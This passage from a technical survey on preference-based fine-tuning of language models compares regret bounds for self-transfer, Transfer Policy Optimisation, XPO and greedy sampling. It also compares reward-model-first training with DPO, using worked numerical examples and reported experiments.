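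The proof also treats regret before T0 as a constant. This regret does not grow with T, but the √(C × T) bound puts it at G × C/beta, which is about 850 at beta = 0.5 and C = 7.3. That is larger than √T until T reaches 715,000. In general, a learner that switches at T0 needs about C × T0 rounds before the complexity of the class stops dominating its total regret and the total looks like √T.

After T0, the learner has to keep retraining its offline policy as data accumulate. If a policy trained on n rounds of data loses 1/√n per round, a learner that trains only once, at round 10,000, loses 0.01 in every later round, or 9,900 in total by round one million. The proof recomputes the policy every round, which reduces the total loss to 1,800. Retraining only when the data have doubled takes seven runs of RPO and gives a total of about 2,140. The schedule therefore has two stages, with one rule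 before T0 and another after it, but unlike in explore-then-commit, the learner never commits to a single policy.

A later version of the preprint replaces the switch with a mixture. The learner divides the run into blocks, and in every block it runs the online algorithm for a fraction alpha of the rounds and the offline policy for the rest. The online rounds contribute about √(alpha × C × T) to regret, leaving out factors of R. With alpha = exp(−R/beta), alpha × C is at most 1, so this term does not depend on C either.

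This version does not require the learner to know T0, but the complexity term takes longer to fade. Early on, the bound on the offline rounds is about √(C × T)/alpha, because the online algorithm's guarantee applies to only a small share of the data. Recalculating T0 with this larger regret multiplies the time the complexity term takes to fade by 1/alpha², which is 55 at beta = 0.5 and 5 × 10^8 at beta = 0.1. Huang and colleagues also suggest letting alpha shrink gradually towards zero once the run is long enough.

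The abstracts of both preprint versions state a √T bound that is independent of complexity measures. The abstract that Huang and colleagues published at the ICML conference omits the bound and mentions only provable benefits over standard online learning. Their poster for the paper includes it, with the condition that T is large enough.

### What "independent of complexity" leaves in

The notation in these results omits logarithmic factors, including log |Pi|. This matters little for a short list of hypotheses. In the search among 1,000 responses, log |Pi| is 6.9. But if 1,000 responses have unrelated rewards, a grid of 50 values for each reward gives a logarithm of about 3,900, so the regret bound is about √(3,900 × T). This bound grows with the number of responses at the same rate as an ordinary bandit bound. Unrelated prompts also increase the logarithm, which is about 11,700 for 1,000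 prompts with three responses each.

For rewards linear in d features, self-transfer removes one of the two factors of d under the square root in XPO's bound. The other factor, which comes from log |Pi|, remains, so the bound still grows like √(d × T).

In appendix E.3, Huang and colleagues describe the disappearance of C as a fundamental difference from reward maximisation, where lower bounds depend on such measures. The difference does exist for some small classes. In the standard hard problem for bandits, one of K responses beats the others by about √(K/T). With K hypotheses, the logarithm is only log K, but without a KL term every algorithm has worst-case regret of order √(K × T). With a fixed beta, the optimal policies for all K hypotheses cover one another, so the learner gains almost nothing by identifying the true hypothesis.

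Some waiting is unavoidable, though. Ji and colleagues prove that with K unrelated responses, worst-case regret grows like √(K × T) for roughly the first K/beta² rounds. The C/beta² in T0 has the same form as K/beta². The factor G², which makes T0 extremely large at small beta, has no counterpart in their lower bounds and may come only from the method of proof.

The appendix also compares self-transfer with the two-stage sampling of Zhao and colleagues. To come within epsilon of the optimum, two-stage sampling needs about max(D²/beta², 1/(beta × epsilon)) samples, while self-transfer needs about 1/epsilon² once T0 has passed. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the 1/epsilon rate is better but object to D, which depends on the rarest prompt and so can grow with the number of prompts. Their own largest coefficient, of order exp(4R/beta), does not grow with the number of prompts.

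The objection matters only when D is very large. For epsilon = 0.01 and beta = 0.5, two-stage sampling needs max(4 × D², 200) samples and self-transfer needs at least 13,400 × C because of T0, ignoring the factors of exp(R) and the logarithm of the class size that both bounds share. Self-transfer therefore has the smaller bound only if D² exceeds about 3,350 × C. Prompts that are rare enough to make D² that large, and too dissimilar for the learner to generalise between them, would also increase log |Pi|, which appears in both bounds.

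### Whether one rule can do as well

Greedy sampling applies one rule throughout, and the only complexity measure in Wang and colleagues' theorem for it is the logarithm of the class size. The table compares this result with the one for self-transfer, omitting constants. N is the number of candidate reward functions.

| | Self-transfer | Greedy sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Regret bound | exp(2R) × √(T × log \|Pi\|) | (1/beta) × exp(2/beta) × log T × log(N × T) |
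| Valid from | T0, plus the regret before it | round 2 |
| Reward range | 0 to R | 0 to 1 |
| Must know in advance | C, or an upper bound on it | nothing about complexity |
| Each update | a minimax problem over policies and rewards | a maximum-likelihood fit |

Both results assume the Bradley-Terry model and a class that contains the right answer. Their regret excludes the second response, which is drawn from pi_ref.

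In the earlier example of a search among 1,000 responses, with beta = 0.5, R = 1 and 100 million rounds, the regret bounds are about 14,000 for greedy sampling, 190,000 for self-transfer and 525,000 for XPO. A learner that always used pi_ref would have a regret of about 218,000. The bounds here omit all logarithms except log N and, for greedy sampling, one factor of log T. The self-transfer figure also leaves out regret before T0. Including universal constants would make all the bounds larger, and the explicit constants known for greedy sampling with observed rewards are in the dozens.

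Greedy sampling's advantage here does not depend on the choice of numbers. For R = 1, both theorems rely on the same limit on probability ratios, exp(2/beta), which is slightly below G. The greedy bound is therefore at most G/beta times logarithmic factors. Self-transfer's bound applies only from T0, and √T0 is already (G/beta) × √C. If the notation hides logarithms of the class size, as it does in Huang and colleagues' paper, the greedy bound is never larger than self-transfer's whenever self-transfer has a complexity-free guarantee. The gap widens as T grows, since the greedy bound grows like a power of log T and self-transfer's grows like √T.

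At small beta, neither result is useful for realistic run lengths. In the same search at beta = 0.1, the greedy bound after 100 million rounds exceeds the number of rounds, and T0 is about 2 × 10^22. XPO's bound is about 6 million, compared with 31 million for a learner that stays at pi_ref. The optimistic rule that Wang and colleagues analyse has a smaller bound, about 10,000 for an eluder dimension of roughly 1,000. It is also a single rule, and its bound has no exponential factor or waiting period.

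The √T in self-transfer comes from the analysis of RPO, which treats the shortfall as proportional to the reward error instead of its square. A different offline step would give a faster rate on the same data. For observed rewards, the error bound of Wang and colleagues holds for data from any sequence of policies, including another learner's. If the learner fits the rewards to those data and deploys the policy that is optimal for the fit, its shortfall after t rounds is at most about exp(2/beta) × log N/(beta × t), as long as the policies that gathered the data satisfy the usual limits. At beta = 0.5 and log N = 6.9, this drops below the RPO bound's √(log N/t), with that bound's exp(2R) left out, after about 82,000 rounds. T0 for the same problem is 98,000. Refitting in every round then adds regret that grows like log T. By these bounds, plain maximum likelihood gives the learner everything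 it could gain from a pessimistic second stage.

Pessimism has a clearer advantage when the data cover pi* much better than the lemma guarantees. In the three-response example at beta = 0.1, the coverage of pi* by pi_ref is about 3, while the lemma's bound is 1.9 billion. RPO's error bound depends on the actual coverage, so its policy has a good guarantee from early on, with no factor exponential in 1/beta. The greedy proof cannot use the low coverage of pi* directly, because it requires coverage of every policy between pi* and the learner's own. But the actual coverage depends on pi*, which the learner doesn't know, so it cannot check when RPO's policy is good enough to switch to. The theorem guarantees that switching is safe only from T0, long after it would in fact have been safe.

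Greedy sampling can also stall on the two-response problem where online DPO stalls. A self-transfer learner that starts with XPO avoids this because of XPO's exploration term, so a learner that ran XPO throughout would avoid it too.

The single rule also requires less computation. Greedy sampling needs one likelihood fit per update, whereas RPO must search jointly over reward functions and policies, including averages of policies. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that solving several such minimax problems limits the use of their algorithm for fine-tuning language models. Their practical version trains a single policy in each iteration, by DPO or a similar method, instead of computing separate online and offline policies, so their experiments with language models do not test self-transfer.

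## Borrowing policies from existing reward models

Transfer Policy Optimisation (TPO), the algorithm of Huang and colleagues, combines self-transfer with borrowing policies from existing reward models. People still label every comparison, and the source reward models only influence which responses people see. A bad source can therefore waste rounds but cannot corrupt the labels.

The closed form for the optimal policy turns each of W source reward models into a source policy, whose value gap Delta_w is J(pi*) minus the policy's value. In the three-response example at beta = 0.5, a source that scores A at 0.5 instead of 1 has a gap of 0.062, and one that reverses all three rewards has a gap of 0.575, compared with 0.154 for pi_ref. The gaps are unknown to the learner, but it can add pi_ref to the list as the optimal policy for a constant reward, which keeps the smallest gap, Delta, no larger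 than pi_ref's. A language model can also serve as a source, with its log-probabilities as rewards.

### One block of the algorithm

With source models, TPO keeps the block schedule of self-transfer. It runs XPO or another online algorithm for the first fraction alpha of each block's rounds, and that algorithm uses only data from earlier rounds in which it ran. In each remaining round, TPO estimates the value of every source policy and of the self-transfer policy, then deploys the one with the highest estimate. At the end of the run, it returns RPO's policy.

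### Judging sources high and the learner's own policy low

TPO measures values as gains over pi_ref. Its estimate for source w is

(estimated lead in average reward over pi_ref) − beta × KL(pi_w ‖ pi_ref) + 16 × exp(2R) × √(log(|Pi| × W × T/delta)/N_w),

where N_w counts the rounds in which the learner has deployed that source. With high probability, the last term makes the estimate at least as high as the true value. If a source looks better than it is, the learner deploys it, N_w rises and the estimate falls.

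This correction works because a source policy never changes. The self-transfer policy changes as labels arrive, so the learner cannot count how often it has tried the current version, and how well the data cover that version is unknown. TPO therefore uses a lower bound for this policy, based on the least favourable reward function that RPO considers. The learner deploys the self-transfer policy only when this lower bound exceeds the optimistic estimate for every source, which means the policy is better than the best source.

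The lower bound becomes tight once the data cover pi* well. The learner can compute this bound without knowing the coverage, so it can switch long before the round T0 at which theory guarantees good coverage.

### The regret bound

Huang and colleagues prove that, from the end of the first block onwards, the regret after t rounds is at most the sum of three terms, up to logarithms:

- **Online learning:** R × exp(2R) × √(alpha × C × t), where C is the complexity of the policy class.
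- **Best candidate:** the sum, over rounds s in the second part of each block, of the smaller of Delta and R × exp(2R) × min(Cov_s, √C/alpha)/√s. Cov_s is the coverage of pi* by the average of all policies used so far.
- **Search:** the smaller of exp(2R) × √((1 − alpha) × W × t) and the sum of exp(4R)/Delta_w over all sources with a positive gap.

The second term never adds more than the best source's gap, and it adds less once the self-transfer policy improves. The third is the usual regret from finding the best of W options. Ruling out a source with gap Delta_w takes about 1/Delta_w² trials, and each trial adds Delta_w to the regret.

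With W = 4 and Delta = 0.1, and leaving out the factors of R, the search term grows like √(4 × t) for 400 rounds and then stays at or below W/Delta = 40. The best source adds 0.1 of regret per round. By round 1,600, which is W²/Delta², the two total about 200. Up to this point, the bound on regret from borrowing is of order W × √t. Afterwards the search term is below √t, and regret depends mainly on how fast the self-transfer policy improves. The total grows like √t without the factor C only once the data cover pi* well, which can take much longer than 1,600 rounds.

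A useful source can lower the regret bound in the search for one good response among 1,000, where C is about 957 at beta = 0.1. A source that recognises the good response but scores it 0.68 instead of 1 has a gap of about 0.1. By round 1,600, XPO's bound is about 1,240 without the source and about 200 with it. A learner that stayed at pi_ref would lose 500. The source policy gives the good response 47% of the time, so its coverage coefficient for pi* is only 1.9. If most of the data come from this source, the bound on the self-transfer policy's shortfall drops below 0.1 within about 400 rounds.

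The constants make a considerable difference. Suppose R = 1, the policy class has 1,000 members, the run lasts a million rounds and delta is 0.01. The learner then has to deploy a source about 370,000 times before that source's bonus falls below 1, which is the full range of the reward. Until then, the bonuses outweigh any difference between the sources, and the rule mostly cycles through them.

### When too few rounds go to online learning

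At beta = 0.1 and R = 1, setting alpha = exp(−R/beta) leaves about 45 of every million rounds for online learning. Such a small share is safe only if the sources produce useful data.

Suppose the only source swaps the rewards of A and B in the earlier problem, where pi_ref gives A once in about 8,100 answers. As before, the source's value gap is only 0.13, although it almost never gives A. The self-transfer policy then has only the guarantee that contains √C/alpha. The table uses C = 2, the largest possible value for two responses, and omits factors of R and logarithms.

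| alpha | Online rounds in a million | Bound on total regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1/22,000 | 45 | 130,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 129,000 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 24,500 |
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 3,800 |
| 1 (XPO alone) | 1,000,000 | 1,400 |

This source has a similar value gap to the helpful one in the search, so when beta is small, a source's value is a poor guide to how useful its data will be. Huang and colleagues advise developers who trust a source to choose a larger alpha. But alpha is the share of rounds that do not use the sources, so their own bound implies that these developers should choose a smaller one.

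### Choosing sources by win rate

For each prompt, the practical version of TPO chooses between the sources and the current policy, which it trains by DPO, IPO or XPO. It uses a standard bandit rule that scores each option by its estimated win rate against the current policy, plus a bonus for options with few trials, and picks the option with the highest score. The current policy's own win rate is fixed at 0.5, so the learner stops borrowing once no source seems likely to beat the current policy.

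Huang and colleagues justify this with a lemma that links win rates to coverage. If a policy beats pi* with probability p, its coverage coefficient for pi* is at least

1/√((g + 2p) × log((1 + g)/g)) for every g > 0.

A policy that almost never beats pi* must therefore cover it badly. But every coverage coefficient is at least 1, and the bound exceeds 1 only if p, the policy's probability of beating pi*, is below 1/4. With rewards between 0 and 1, even the worst response beats the best 27% of the time, so the lemma cannot be used to exclude any source.

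A high win rate does not guarantee good coverage either. In the three-response example, "always A" beats pi* 55% of the time but has an infinite coverage coefficient, while pi_ref beats pi* 43% of the time and has a coefficient of 1.53. Win rates do not account for the KL penalty. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this gap between theory and practice but still favour sources with very high win rates because data on high-reward responses may help training.

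### The summarisation experiment

The experiment trained T5-small, a model with fewer than 100 million parameters, to summarise news articles from the XSum dataset. A reward model built on Llama-3-8B stood in for human annotators. The four sources were ROUGE and BERTScore, which measure how similar a summary is to the human-written one in the dataset, and the larger models T5-base and T5-large.

Training ran for three iterations of 10,000 prompts. For each prompt, the current model generated 36 summaries. The chosen source selected its top 4 from 32 of them, and these joined the remaining 4. The simulated annotator scored all eight, and the best and worst became a training pair. The sources therefore filtered the model's own output. Training on summaries generated by T5-base and T5-large worked less well, perhaps because T5-small was unlikely to produce similar text.

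The table shows how often the practical version of TPO beat each alternative, in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals over three random seeds.

| Training method | Iteration | No transfer | ROUGE only | T5-large only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 52.1 ± 1.2 | 53.1 ± 1.1 | 49.5 ± 0.9 |
| DPO | 2 | 53.3 ± 1.6 | 54.5 ± 1.3 | 49.1 ± 0.4 |
| DPO | 3 | 54.0 ± 1.2 | 53.3 ± 1.5 | 50.6 ± 0.3 |
| IPO | 3 | 55.3 ± 1.1 | 51.8 ± 0.5 | 50.3 ± 0.5 |
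| XPO | 3 | 52.2 ± 1.6 | 53.8 ± 2.9 | 49.2 ± 1.1 |

T5-large was the best source and ROUGE the worst. TPO beat training without transfer in every iteration with all three methods, and it stayed within a point of parity with the model that used only T5-large. The bandit rule therefore did about as well on this task as choosing the best source in advance. By the third iteration of the DPO runs, the sources' win rates had fallen and the learner had switched back to ordinary online learning.

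TPO's gain over no transfer is small, and part of it could come from choosing among more summaries. The ROUGE-only runs are a partial check, because they filtered just as many summaries. With DPO, TPO's final lead over those runs was about the same as its lead over no transfer, which suggests that extra sampling alone did little.

The experiment does not show how many human labels TPO would save, since it does not compare the number of labels needed to reach the same quality. It also does not test the regret theorem, because the learner did not estimate values and the simulated annotator always preferred the higher-scoring summary, whereas the theory assumes random labels.

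### Biased labels instead of borrowed policies

Reward models can also replace the annotators. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025) uses a bandit rule to choose which of several reward models labels each pair during online DPO. This saves human effort, but the reward models' errors enter the data.

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) analyses how much such errors increase regret. In each of T rounds, M sources label the same pair of responses, one from the learner and one from a fixed reference policy. Each source's preference probabilities may differ from the true ones by a total of at most omega over the run. The paper uses preference regret, as in POPO's guarantee, with the reference policy as the opponent and regret calculated from the true preferences.

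Ignoring logarithms and the dimension of the problem, the algorithm's regret is at most about √(T/M) + omega when the learner knows how its actions change the state, as a language model does. No algorithm can guarantee regret below about the larger of these two terms. The proof for the omega term uses two responses, one that truly beats the reference policy with probability 1/2 + omega/T and one that does so with probability 1/2. Every source labels at random, so the learner cannot tell which response is better. The problem has two versions, one for each response being the better one, and in at least one of them the learner's expected regret is at least omega/2.

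With a million rounds and four sources, √(T/M) is 500, so bias dominates once the sources are wrong by more than 0.05 percentage points on average. If they are wrong by 5 points, omega is 50,000, and adding more sources with the same bias does not help.

Ignoring the bias can lead to much higher regret. Shi and colleagues construct a problem in which a learner that pools all the labels and treats them as unbiased has regret of order omega × √T. For omega = 100, that is 100,000, compared with 600 for their algorithm. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons it was very uncertain about, because bias in those labels would shift its estimates most. It requires an upper bound on omega, and its guarantee fails if that bound is too low.

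In TPO, human labels eventually show that a source is bad, so the regret from trying each bad source is at most about exp(4R)/Delta_w, however long the run lasts. The regret from biased labels has no such limit, because omega grows with T if the average error stays the same. So when human labels are affordable, using an imperfect reward model to propose responses is safer than using it to label them.

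### Adding existing preference data

Developers often have preference data from earlier projects. In *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024) add gamma of these comparisons to XPO's loss and leave the algorithm otherwise almost unchanged, so the same rule still applies in every round. They assume that the old labels follow the same preferences as the new ones, which means the old data may be incomplete but are not biased.

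For rewards linear in d features, Bose and colleagues let d_hyb be the number of feature directions that the old data barely cover. They state that the best policy found after T online comparisons is suboptimal by about R × exp(2R) × √(d × d_hyb/T). Their lower bound for purely online learning is √(d²/T). With d = 100 and d_hyb = 10, the formula implies that the learner needs a tenth as many online comparisons as in purely online learning.

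The proof does not support so large a saving. It drops the well-covered directions from a sum, but each of them still contributes about

log(1 + 4 × T/(gamma × c)),

where c is the average squared difference between the two responses' features in that direction. This is a constant when gamma is proportional to T. A larger gamma reduces it, but the bound also contains a factor of 1 + gamma/T, which cancels the benefit. The old data therefore remove at most a logarithmic factor for each direction they cover, and it does not follow that the method beats the online lower bound.

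Old data can still help in practice. Bose and colleagues simulated a problem with 500 responses and 100 features, starting with 500 comparisons between responses from pi_ref. Their method's regret grew more slowly than that of online DPO or VPO, even when the initial comparisons counted towards the total number of samples.

Old labels may also come from an unreliable annotator. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) covers this case for a learner that later observes numerical rewards and gives a regret bound that depends on the amount of old data and the annotator's competence.

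## Training a reward model first or optimising the policy directly on the same data

A learner is usually called two-stage if it fits a separate reward model first and one-stage if it uses DPO. Most studies of this choice compare the final policies that the two methods produce from the same data. Their results apply to regret only if an online learner repeats the update each round.

### When both methods reach the same policy

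Suppose the reward class contains exactly the implicit rewards of the policies in the policy class, and both methods solve their optimisation problems exactly. Both then maximise the same likelihood over the same functions, so they learn the same reward function, up to a constant for each prompt. The optimal policy for that reward function is the policy DPO learns.

In the earlier example, A won 62 of 100 comparisons with B, and the fitted reward gap was 0.49. With a uniform pi_ref and beta = 0.5, the optimal policy for these rewards produces A 2.7 times as often as B. DPO gives the same ratio because that ratio makes the implicit reward gap 0.49.

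*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves versions of this equivalence that hold however small or narrow the dataset is. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that with unlimited data the equivalence holds even if the shared class does not contain the true reward function. A reward model also cannot hold more information about people's preferences than its training data and starting model. Reward-first methods often do better in practice, even though this reasoning implies that the extra stage should never help.

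### When one class is too small

The equivalence can fail if the two classes differ. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with three responses, where A and B are equally good and C is worse. Let their rewards be 1, 1 and 0, with a uniform pi_ref and beta = 0.1. Suppose a restricted class can only assign scores that put C exactly halfway between A and B. People prefer A to C and B to C 73% of the time, but raising A's score above C's puts B's score below C's by the same amount, so the best fit gives all three the same score.

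The table shows the value J that each method reaches with unlimited data from pi_ref. The optimal policy has a value of 0.959.

| Restricted class | Reward model first | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Policies only | 0.890 | 0.667 |
| Reward functions only | 0.667 | 0.959 |
| Both | 0.667 | 0.667 |

In the first row, the reward model correctly ranks C last, and the reward-first learner picks the best policy it can represent, which almost always outputs A (or almost always B). DPO stays at pi_ref. In the second row, the reward model is constant, so the reward-first learner stays at pi_ref, while DPO finds pi*.

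Shi and colleagues prove that the same ordering holds in general. With unlimited data, the reward-first method is at least as good as DPO if only the policy class is too small, and DPO is at least as good if only the reward class is too small. If both classes are too small and they differ from each other, either method can be better.

New labels can help when the reward and policy classes have the same restriction. Suppose the learner refits to batches from its own policy and happens to produce A slightly more often than B. The next batch then has more comparisons of A with C than of B with C, which raises A's score further. At beta = 0.1, each refit roughly triples a small imbalance, and the policy ends up close to the best one in its class. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO can beat both offline methods in such cases. A reward-first learner refitted to the same labels would improve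 in the same way, so the gain comes from the data and not from leaving out the reward model. Shi and colleagues also prove that online DPO cannot always close the gap when only the policy class is too small, even with a sampling rule designed to make its loss track J.

The experiments used GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), with a second GPT-2 model as the true reward. The reward-first method did better than online DPO when half of the policy's layers were frozen. Online DPO did better when the whole policy was trainable but only the reward model's last layers were. The first result overstates the reward-first method's performance, because the learner received the true reward function instead of estimating it.

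### Different numbers of features

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compared the methods on n comparisons from a fixed dataset, with d_R features for rewards and d_P features for policies. They measured how much less reward the final policy earns than the best possible policy. Leaving out coverage, logarithms and the bias that the KL penalty causes, this shortfall is about

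- √(d_R/n) for the reward-first method;
- d_P/(beta × n) for DPO.

When d_R = 10, d_P = 100 and beta = 0.1, the reward-first bound is 0.032 after 10,000 comparisons and DPO's is 0.1. The bounds are equal at 100,000 comparisons. After a million, DPO's bound is lower, at 0.001 compared with 0.003.

A reward-first learner can remove the bias by setting beta to 0 in its second stage, but doing so in DPO would make its bound infinite. If DPO uses a beta of about √(d_P/n), its bound becomes √(d_P/n), and the comparison depends only on which class has more features.

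The rates in n differ at least partly because of how the bounds were proved. If rewards and policies use the same features, both methods fit the same logistic regression, and Shi and colleagues point out that they then need the same number of samples. Nika and colleagues' bounds still differ in that case, because their DPO proof uses the curvature of the KL term, while their reward-first bound is proportional to the reward error itself. Zhao and colleagues have since proved a 1/n rate on J for the reward-first method as well, in their analysis of two-stage sampling.

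Nika and colleagues also consider a true reward that differs from its best linear approximation by up to epsilon. The reward-first bound then gains a term of 2 × epsilon, which more data cannot reduce. Lowering beta as n grows can shrink the corresponding term in the DPO bound, provided the policy class contains pi*.

### Responses that the data do not cover

Suppose pi_ref gives A and B half the time each and C once in a million times, and all three have the same reward. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons will probably not contain C. A policy that gives A and B 45% of the time each and C 10% of the time still predicts the correct preference probability between A and B, so it has the same DPO loss as pi_ref on a dataset without C. At beta = 0.5, however, the KL penalty makes its J 0.53 lower than that of pi_ref. The penalty is infinite if pi_ref never gives C.

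*The Importance of Online Data* uses this kind of example to prove that offline DPO has no performance guarantee unless pi_ref covers every policy. The reward-first method needs less coverage because its second stage samples from the policy being trained and can measure the KL penalty on those samples. If the reward model's scores lie between −R' and R', the final policy's KL divergence from pi_ref is at most 2R'/beta, so pi_ref only has to cover policies within that distance. For both methods, the bound on the final policy's shortfall is the coverage coefficient times the square root of the average squared reward error.

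This separation depends on the limit on scores. According to the paper, a reward model with unlimited scores could fail on the same example. DPO's implicit reward for C has no such limit, so the two methods again search different classes. XPO's theorem limits policies directly by bounding their probability ratios to pi_ref. Even with a limit, the required coverage may be large. At R' = 1 and beta = 0.1, the permitted KL divergence is 20, and the coverage coefficient can grow exponentially with this divergence.

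The second stage is "online" here only in that it generates new responses. Unlike online RLHF, it collects no new human labels. DPO can use such responses too. The paper's algorithm, HyPO, adds to the DPO loss a KL penalty estimated from them. In a summarisation task with Pythia-2.8B, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% and a KL divergence from pi_ref of 49, compared with 44.4% and 69 for DPO. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for the second stage, had a higher win rate than HyPO.

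### A controlled comparison

Swamy and colleagues tested whether the gap persists when both methods share as much as possible. They trained Pythia models to summarise posts, starting from the same fine-tuned model and using the same human comparisons. The reward model had the same architecture as the policy, plus one layer that produced a score. For the reward-first method, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. Both methods then used the DPO loss with the same settings, so policy training differed only in the data.

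*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports the win rates in the table, which are measured against human-written summaries with GPT-4o as the judge and three seeds per method.

| Training | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two epochs | 52.2 | – |
| Reward model, then DPO on its labels | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Offline DPO, then DPO on the reward model's labels | 59.3 | 59.4 |

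The reward model improved on offline DPO by about six points without any new human labels. Swamy and colleagues considered five existing or plausible explanations:

- Samples from the current policy might be valuable in themselves. But the reward model labelled them, so they contained no new information about people's preferences.
- Offline DPO might control the KL divergence poorly, as the coverage argument implies. But both methods used the same penalty here, and adding a KL term to DPO had not fully closed the gap in earlier work.
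- Extra samples might make optimisation easier. But nearly tripling the number of training prompts raised the win rates by only 0.5 and 0.4 points.
- Reward models might make better use of varied data. But the gap remained when all the training responses came from one model. Offline DPO scored 56.8, and a further round with the reward model's labels raised this to 65.2.
- Reward models might generalise better to unfamiliar responses. They did, but they also predicted held-out comparisons from the original dataset better, which this explanation does not account for.

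These tests do not show that coverage is unimportant. They show that it is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

### Why judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues propose that one can often judge a response with a simple rule even when producing a good one is complicated. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples. Fitting a reward model first therefore limits the search to policies that are optimal for simple reward functions, whereas DPO searches among all policies.

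A language model chooses one token at a time, so its policy must also account for how each choice affects the rest of the response. Suppose a two-word response has reward 1 if the second word is right and 0 otherwise, and pi_ref gets the second word right half the time after one first word and a tenth of the time after another. At beta = 0.5, the optimal policy must choose between these first words as if they were worth 0.72 and 0.25, although neither affects the reward. A reward model only has to identify the right second word.

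If this explanation is right, the gap should disappear when judging is no easier than writing. In one test, the models wrote two-word summaries, which require almost no planning, and training on the reward model's labels raised the win rate only from 21.9 to 23.2. In a second test, the true reward was overlap with a reference summary, and the score went from 0.354 to 0.352. The second test is weaker evidence because the reward model had no access to the reference summaries and could not score overlap reliably, so its labels might have been unhelpful under any of the explanations.

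Shi and colleagues support this idea theoretically. In a two-token problem with d features, the reward for the first token depends on only k of them, but the optimal policy depends on all d. With n comparisons, a reward model can estimate reward gaps with a squared error of about (k log d)/n, while DPO's error is at least about d/n.

The advantage is modest at realistic sizes. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B, and Shi and colleagues cite a study in which an effective reward model used 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. With all constants set to 1, the reward model's error is then 1.6 to 2.9 times smaller than DPO's. DPO's lower bound applies only when n is at least about d², or 17 million comparisons. The reward model's bound assumes a search over subsets of features, which is infeasible at this size. A faster method has a guarantee of only √(k × log d/n), which is worse than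 DPO's upper bound of d/n when n is at least d².

The experiments support the practical claim better than the theorem does. On datasets of 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, separate reward models outperformed DPO's implicit rewards as the dataset shrank.

Supporters of DPO can argue that a separate reward model helps only if it is good. Shi and colleagues note that DPO beat PPO in the original DPO paper, where the reward model was relatively weak, but PPO did better in later studies with better reward models. Swamy and colleagues used the DPO loss even in the runs where they trained a reward model first, so their results support using a separate reward model but are not evidence for a more complex training algorithm.

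### What carries over to regret

If the reward and policy classes match and each update is exact, both methods produce the same policy from the same data in every round, so they sample from the same policies and have the same expected regret. The two-step and single-loss forms of VPO are an example.

If the classes are too small, regret can grow in proportion to T. In the example with two good responses, the best restricted policy loses 0.069 per round compared with pi*, and a learner stuck at pi_ref loses 0.293. The regret theorems for XPO, VPO and greedy sampling exclude this case by assuming that the class contains the true reward function or the optimal policy.

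Training a separate reward model could also reduce regret by making better use of human labels. Swamy and colleagues found that the reward-first method stayed 10 to 12 points ahead as they trained on smaller and smaller subsets of the dataset, but they expect the gap to vanish with unlimited data. If so, fitting a reward model first would reduce regret mainly in the early rounds and might not change how fast regret grows with T.
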